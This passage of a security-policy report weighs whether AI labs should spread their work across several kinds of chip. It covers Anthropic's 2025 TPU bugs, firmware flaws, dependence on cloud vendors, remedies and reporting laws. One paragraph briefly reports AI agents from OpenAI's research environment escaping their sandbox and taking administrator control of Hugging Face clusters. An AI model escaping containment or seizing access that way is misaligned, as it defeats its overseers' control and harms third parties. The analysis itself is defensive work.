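Even a loss of 63% might not interrupt service to customers, because less than a third of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to serving them. The company could pause research and use the remaining chips for customers, if it had already set up those chips to run the same models. A large training run would be harder to rescue, because it normally uses one kind of chip throughout. Patrick Moorhead, an analyst quoted by 凤凰网, says switching is especially difficult for training. The engineers would have to load the model's last saved state into a program for a different chip and then check whether training continued normally.

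The different chips still share the software layer that assigns work to them. An intruder who controlled that layer might be able to redirect or stop work on all four kinds of chip without finding a flaw in any of them.

### The bugs of August 2025

Using several platforms also creates new faults. For several weeks in August and September 2025, when Claude was running on Trainium, NVIDIA GPUs and TPUs, it sometimes gave poor answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traced the problem to three overlapping bugs. Two occurred only on TPUs, and the third was a routing error.

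The routing error could also have happened at a company with only one kind of chip. It sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. It began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of that model's requests, but a routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic raised the share to 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The error also affected customers who used Claude through Amazon and, very rarely, through Google.

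One of the TPU bugs came from a wrong setting that Anthropic applied on 25 August. It caused the servers to occasionally give a high probability to words that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word.

The other TPU bug was harder to find. To write each word, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next word, discards the unlikely ones and picks from the rest. Anthropic's program calculated the probabilities in a 16-bit format, but Google's compiler, XLA, carried out some of the steps in 32 bits because the TPU handles that format faster. For example, if the most likely word has a probability of 0.3015, the 16-bit format rounds it to about 0.3008. If one step sets the cut-off at 0.3015 and another compares the rounded number with it, the program discards the most likely word.

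In December 2024, Anthropic noticed words disappearing and added a workaround. In late August 2025, its engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a different fault, in a fast method of finding the most likely words, which returned completely wrong results for some batch sizes. Whether the fault appeared depended on which operations ran before it and even on whether debugging tools were on.

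This episode supports both sides. The mix of platforms made the diagnosis harder, because each bug had different symptoms on different hardware, and together they looked like random deterioration. But it also confined two of the bugs to TPU servers, whereas a laboratory using only TPUs would have had them everywhere. A different processor also helped with the diagnosis, since the faulty operation gave correct results on ordinary CPUs. Anthropic's standard tests missed the problem for weeks, however, so a second kind of chip is a useful check only if someone regularly compares the results.

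### Layers that different chips share

Many serious attacks do not involve the accelerator or its driver. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI's research environment broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. According to Nanos and colleagues, the agents had escaped their restricted environment through a server that supplies software packages, and later used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel. At Hugging Face, they gained administrator rights over several clusters. A second brand of chip would have made no difference at any of these steps.

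A flaw in server-management firmware could also affect machines with different accelerators. Most servers contain a baseboard management controller, or BMC, a separate computer that lets administrators restart or repair the machine remotely, even if its operating system has crashed. Many BMCs run MegaRAC, firmware from the company AMI. In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a MegaRAC flaw with the maximum severity score of 10. An attacker who could reach the controller's management interface could take full control without a password. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* lists possible effects including altered firmware, endless restarts and physical damage from excess voltage.

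Attackers have used this flaw. CISA (2025), the American cybersecurity agency, added it to its catalogue of exploited flaws in June 2025, and Eclypsium says it was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue. Eclypsium names Fujitsu, Gigabyte and Supermicro among the manufacturers that use the firmware. Gigabyte and Supermicro both sell servers with NVIDIA's accelerators and servers with AMD's, so a laboratory that bought both kinds could have the same flaw in all its servers.

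There is no public evidence that anyone has used it against an AI laboratory. Eclypsium, which sells protection against such attacks, says only that AI data centres "likely" use the firmware. A well-run data centre keeps its BMCs on a separate network that outsiders can't reach, but Nanos and colleagues found that some neoclouds left theirs open to customers. Google and Amazon design the servers that hold their own chips and may not use MegaRAC in them. Moving from NVIDIA to TPUs can therefore replace more of the shared layers than moving from NVIDIA to AMD in a server from the same manufacturer.

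Different chips can share the software above the driver. NVIDIA and AMD users mostly run PyTorch on Linux, so a malicious change to PyTorch could reach both. Google trains its models with JAX, which would protect it from that change but not from a malicious change to Linux.

All four of Anthropic's chip suppliers depend on the same manufacturers. Chen (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing puts TSMC, HBM, direct leasing at the center*, reports that Anthropic relies on a few companies, mainly in East Asia, for its chips and memory. TSMC in Taiwan makes the processors that NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon design. A war or an earthquake there could stop deliveries of all four. That would severely harm a company trying to grow, but the chips already in data centres would keep working, whereas a faulty driver could stop them suddenly.

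A mix of chips would still rely on HBM from the same three manufacturers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. If researchers found a practical Rowhammer attack on HBM, it might work on several brands of accelerator, although it would probably need separate work on each because they differ in error correction and in how programs reach the memory.

A mix of chips can still help. Drivers and GPU firmware have some of the highest privileges in the stack, so a laboratory is somewhat safer if no single company writes all of them. But the benefit is limited to the layers that differ between the chips.

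### Less scrutiny for less common chips

A rarely studied stack may have more undiscovered flaws than a popular one. Eclypsium's *GPUHammer Vulnerability* makes this argument about GPUs in general. CPUs have had decades of security research, while until recently most GPU research was about graphics. The argument is even stronger for TPUs and Trainium. Anyone can buy an NVIDIA card and intercept the messages between it and its driver, but outside researchers can usually only rent Google's and Amazon's chips, under the owner's supervision. A short list of known flaws in those chips is therefore poor evidence that they are safe.

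Suppliers also differ in how well they treat researchers who look for flaws, and poor treatment may discourage people from looking. Nanos and colleagues report that Google and Microsoft pay six-figure sums for the most serious flaws in their clouds, and that Amazon and Oracle are much less generous. They also criticize AMD for changing the rules of its reward programme and then refusing $10,000 to a researcher who had shown that an attacker could run code on AMD systems. AMD insisted that the researcher stay silent for 124 days instead of the usual 90.

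Attackers face some of the same obstacles. A criminal who cannot buy a TPU has to practise on Google's own machines, where Google may notice. This is less of an obstacle for a state that can bribe an employee or steal the designs. Google and Amazon can also update their own fleets without waiting for customers, so known flaws stay open for less time, but a bad release can also spread faster.

Even a much weaker second stack can be worth having if the aim is to stay in operation. Suppose a laboratory's NVIDIA stack has a 2% yearly risk and it adds an unrelated stack with three times that risk. The chance of losing both in a year is

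0.02 × 0.06 = 0.0012

or 0.12%, compared with 2% for NVIDIA alone. But if the same model runs on both, the chance that a thief can reach it rises to

1 − 0.98 × 0.94 = 0.079

or almost 8%. Poor scrutiny is therefore a strong argument against putting valuable models on an unfamiliar chip, and a weak one against keeping such chips as a reserve.

### From NVIDIA to the cloud companies

A laboratory that moves from NVIDIA to a cloud company's own chip depends less on NVIDIA but more on the cloud company. It can buy NVIDIA's GPUs or rent them from dozens of companies, but Trainium is available only from Amazon, which designs the chip, writes its driver, owns the data centre and employs the administrators. One intruder inside Amazon might therefore get past barriers that separate companies would control if the laboratory rented NVIDIA GPUs elsewhere.

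Much of the industry already depends on a few such companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, a figure that includes both NVIDIA GPUs and custom chips. Their share was 63% in early 2024, though gaps in Epoch's early data may explain part of the rise.

Epoch AI counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company, not the laboratory using them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the capacity they use. OpenAI rents mostly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mostly from Amazon and Google. So if a laboratory that rents NVIDIA GPUs from Amazon switches to Amazon's Trainium chips in the same data centres, it no longer has to trust NVIDIA for that work, and it does not have to trust any new company.

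Relying on the cloud companies also carries commercial risks. According to Forlini, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with it, and that they could put their own needs first or learn about its plans from how it uses their machines. All three have also invested in Anthropic and buy its products, so they would lose money if it failed. A shortage is the more realistic danger, because if an NVIDIA flaw suddenly made TPUs scarce, Google would have to choose between supplying its own laboratory and supplying its cloud customers.

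Anthropic has responded with a programme called Anthropic Direct. Partners will provide the land, power and buildings and manage the data centres, and Anthropic will lease the computing equipment for five years at a cost of $125.2 billion, excluding interest. This should make the company less dependent on its competitors. But the partners' staff will still have physical access to the machines, and using a second operator does not protect against a flaw in the chips' own software.

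### Other remedies

Several other measures address parts of the problem, and most are cheaper than moving to a second chip. The table lists what each is good for, assuming the operator sets it up properly.

| Remedy | What it helps against | What remains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several kinds of chip | A stoppage of one supplier's stack | Theft through any stack that holds the model, and flaws in shared layers | Porting, testing and spare capacity |
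| A virtual machine for each tenant | Container escapes and driver attacks by strangers | Flaws in the virtual-machine software | A little speed, and more work for the provider |
| Dedicated hardware | Attacks by other tenants | Intruders in the customer's own network, and changes left by earlier tenants | Higher rent and idle machines |
| Early notice of flaws | Attacks soon after a flaw becomes public | Flaws that attackers found for themselves, and bad releases | Staff who can test and install fixes at once |
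| Different driver versions in one fleet | A faulty new release | Flaws in code common to both versions | Testing and maintaining two versions |
| Open-source kernel modules | Flaws and hidden changes in one part of the driver | NVIDIA's closed libraries and firmware | Engineers to read and compile the code |
| Independent audit of firmware | Flaws and hidden changes in closed firmware | Whatever NVIDIA changes after the audit | NVIDIA's cooperation, for each release |
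| Confidential computing | A dishonest or hacked cloud provider | Flaws in NVIDIA's own code | Slower data transfers and harder debugging |

For customers who share machines, isolation is the best-supported protection. Nanos and colleagues found platforms that put every container inside a virtual machine much safer than those that relied on containers alone, though they still consider virtual machines risky as the only barrier. They call a design bad if a single mistake immediately exposes another customer, and adding a second brand of chip would not fix that.

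A customer who rents dedicated hardware doesn't share it with other current customers, but a previous customer may have tampered with it. In 2019 Eclypsium demonstrated that a customer of a bare-metal cloud could leave altered firmware on a server's baseboard management controller (BMC), where it would remain for the next customer. The provider therefore has to reinstall this firmware between customers, as it does for the network cards. A laboratory that takes over a used cluster should ask for proof that the firmware was reinstalled.

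NVIDIA gives early notice of flaws through a programme that tells members before publication so that they can prepare a fix. Nanos and colleagues recommend that neoclouds join, but they doubt that such secrecy still works. If a newly released AI model can find a flaw, other people with the same model have probably found it too. They quote Linus Torvalds, who leads the development of Linux, saying that flaws found by AI are "pretty much by definition not secret". A leak also becomes more likely as the programme grows. If each of 100 members had a 1% chance of leaking a notice, the chance of at least one leak would be 63%. Early notice still helps against attackers who wait for the public description, and most members would lose nothing by joining.

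Running two driver versions is the closest a laboratory can get to variety without buying new chips. The delay between updating the first group of machines and the second has to be longer than a fault takes to appear. The B200 fault stopped machines after about 66 days, so a two-week delay would have been too short to reveal it, while a ten-week delay would have saved half the fleet. Ten weeks is a long time to go without security fixes, but NVIDIA maintains several driver branches in parallel and issues fixes for older ones, so both groups could have fixes for known flaws while running different code. This would not help against an attacker inside NVIDIA's build system, who could alter every branch.

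An independent audit could help with that if the auditor compiled the firmware from the source code on separate machines and checked that the result matched NVIDIA's release bit for bit. A difference would reveal tampering like that in the SolarWinds attack. The Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, started a programme in 2023 in which approved companies review device firmware and publish short signed results. Reviews like these are more practical than making all firmware public. But NVIDIA releases firmware with every driver, so last year's audit would provide little assurance about this month's version.

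Confidential computing relies on attestation, so it cannot reveal a malicious change that NVIDIA has already signed. OpenAI wrote in 2024, as quoted by Eclypsium, that confidential computing on CPUs had had vulnerabilities and that "we cannot expect GPU equivalents to be flawless". Confidential computing is still worth using on rented machines, because an attacker inside the cloud company is at least as plausible as one inside NVIDIA.

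A laboratory that mainly fears theft should therefore spend on isolation, prompt fixes and limits on outbound traffic before it buys a second kind of chip. For a laboratory that mainly fears a stoppage, buying one is the only remedy in the table that would keep it working if NVIDIA's whole stack failed, but it is also the most expensive. Gil Luria, another analyst quoted by 凤凰网, doubts that smaller companies would find it worth the effort. They could instead arrange to use another company's models during an outage, preferably ones that run on different chips.

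### Proposals for critical-infrastructure status and diversity rules

Some writers want governments to treat AI data centres like power stations or water supplies. Eclypsium, which sells security to data centres and so has a commercial interest in this view, says they are "rapidly becoming critical infrastructure". The British government gave data centres in general this status in September 2024. This brought help from the authorities in a crisis but did not itself impose new security duties. In the United States, information technology is already one of 16 critical sectors, so a separate label for AI would matter mostly if Congress or a regulator attached duties to it.

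Rules that require diversity have precedents in other industries. Geer and colleagues wanted no operating system to run on more than half of the computers in a critical industry. The five large American laboratories have 50–70% of their capacity on NVIDIA's chips, which would put them at or over that limit. The European Union's 2020 guidance on 5G networks recommended that each telephone operator buy from more than one supplier. Since January 2025, before signing a contract for an important computing service, EU banks have had to consider whether the provider would be hard to replace.

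Laboratories could meet an industry-wide limit by each using a different chip, which would make it hard to steal everyone's models through one flaw. A limit for each company would push every laboratory towards a mixed fleet, which would keep the laboratories running but give thieves more ways in. A government would therefore have to decide whether it feared theft or outages more before choosing between the two limits.

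Britain's experience with 5G is also a warning about quotas. In January 2020 the government capped the Chinese supplier Huawei's share of the radio network at 35%, and in July it ordered operators to remove Huawei's equipment by 2027. That left them largely dependent on Ericsson and Nokia, so the government announced £250 million to attract other suppliers. A chip quota would face the same shortage of suppliers and would force some laboratories to install chips and software they had barely tested.

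### What the law already requires

Existing rules in the United States, the European Union and Britain focus on security measures and reporting. The table lists the duties most relevant to a flaw in NVIDIA's products.

| Rule | Who must comply | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of digital products, including NVIDIA | Since September 2026, give early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product |
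| EU NIS2 Directive | Cloud and data-centre companies, among others | Manage supply-chain risks, and give early warning of significant incidents within 24 hours |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure, and report serious incidents without undue delay |
| UK NIS Regulations | Cloud companies, among others | Report incidents with a substantial impact within 72 hours |
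| US securities rules | Companies listed on American stock exchanges | Disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material |
| US federal patching directive | Civilian federal agencies | Fix the flaws in CISA's catalogue by a set date |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days; the largest must also publish how they protect unreleased weights |

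None of these rules requires a second kind of chip, and some are narrow. CISA listed the MegaRAC flaw on 25 June 2025, and the federal directive gave agencies until 16 July to fix their servers or stop using them (NIST, *CVE-2024-54085*). A private laboratory with the same servers had no such deadline.

Two other measures were meant to widen the duty to report. CIRCIA, an American law passed in 2022, requires CISA to make companies in critical sectors report incidents within 72 hours, but CISA postponed the rule needed to enforce this from October 2025 to May 2026. The British government introduced its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025 to bring larger data centres under the existing regulations, shorten the first reporting deadline to 24 hours and let regulators designate individual suppliers as critical.

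Proposals for sharing information among companies have been vaguer. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a centre through which companies and agencies could exchange warnings about threats to AI. In August 2026 OpenAI published an open letter, co-signed by Anthropic and many others, calling for collective action on cyber defence. Nanos and colleagues complain that the letter consisted mostly of clichés.

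The reporting rules are weakest for theft. Under SB 53, the theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is stricter. It calls for a report within five days of a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, but signing it is voluntary and Meta declined. Under both, reports go to the authorities, not to other laboratories.

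Of the rules in the table, the Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to warning everyone who runs the same stack, because it also requires the manufacturer to inform affected users. But NVIDIA's 24-hour deadline starts only when NVIDIA learns of the attack. If a laboratory discovered a thief using an unknown driver flaw, none of the rules would require it to tell NVIDIA.
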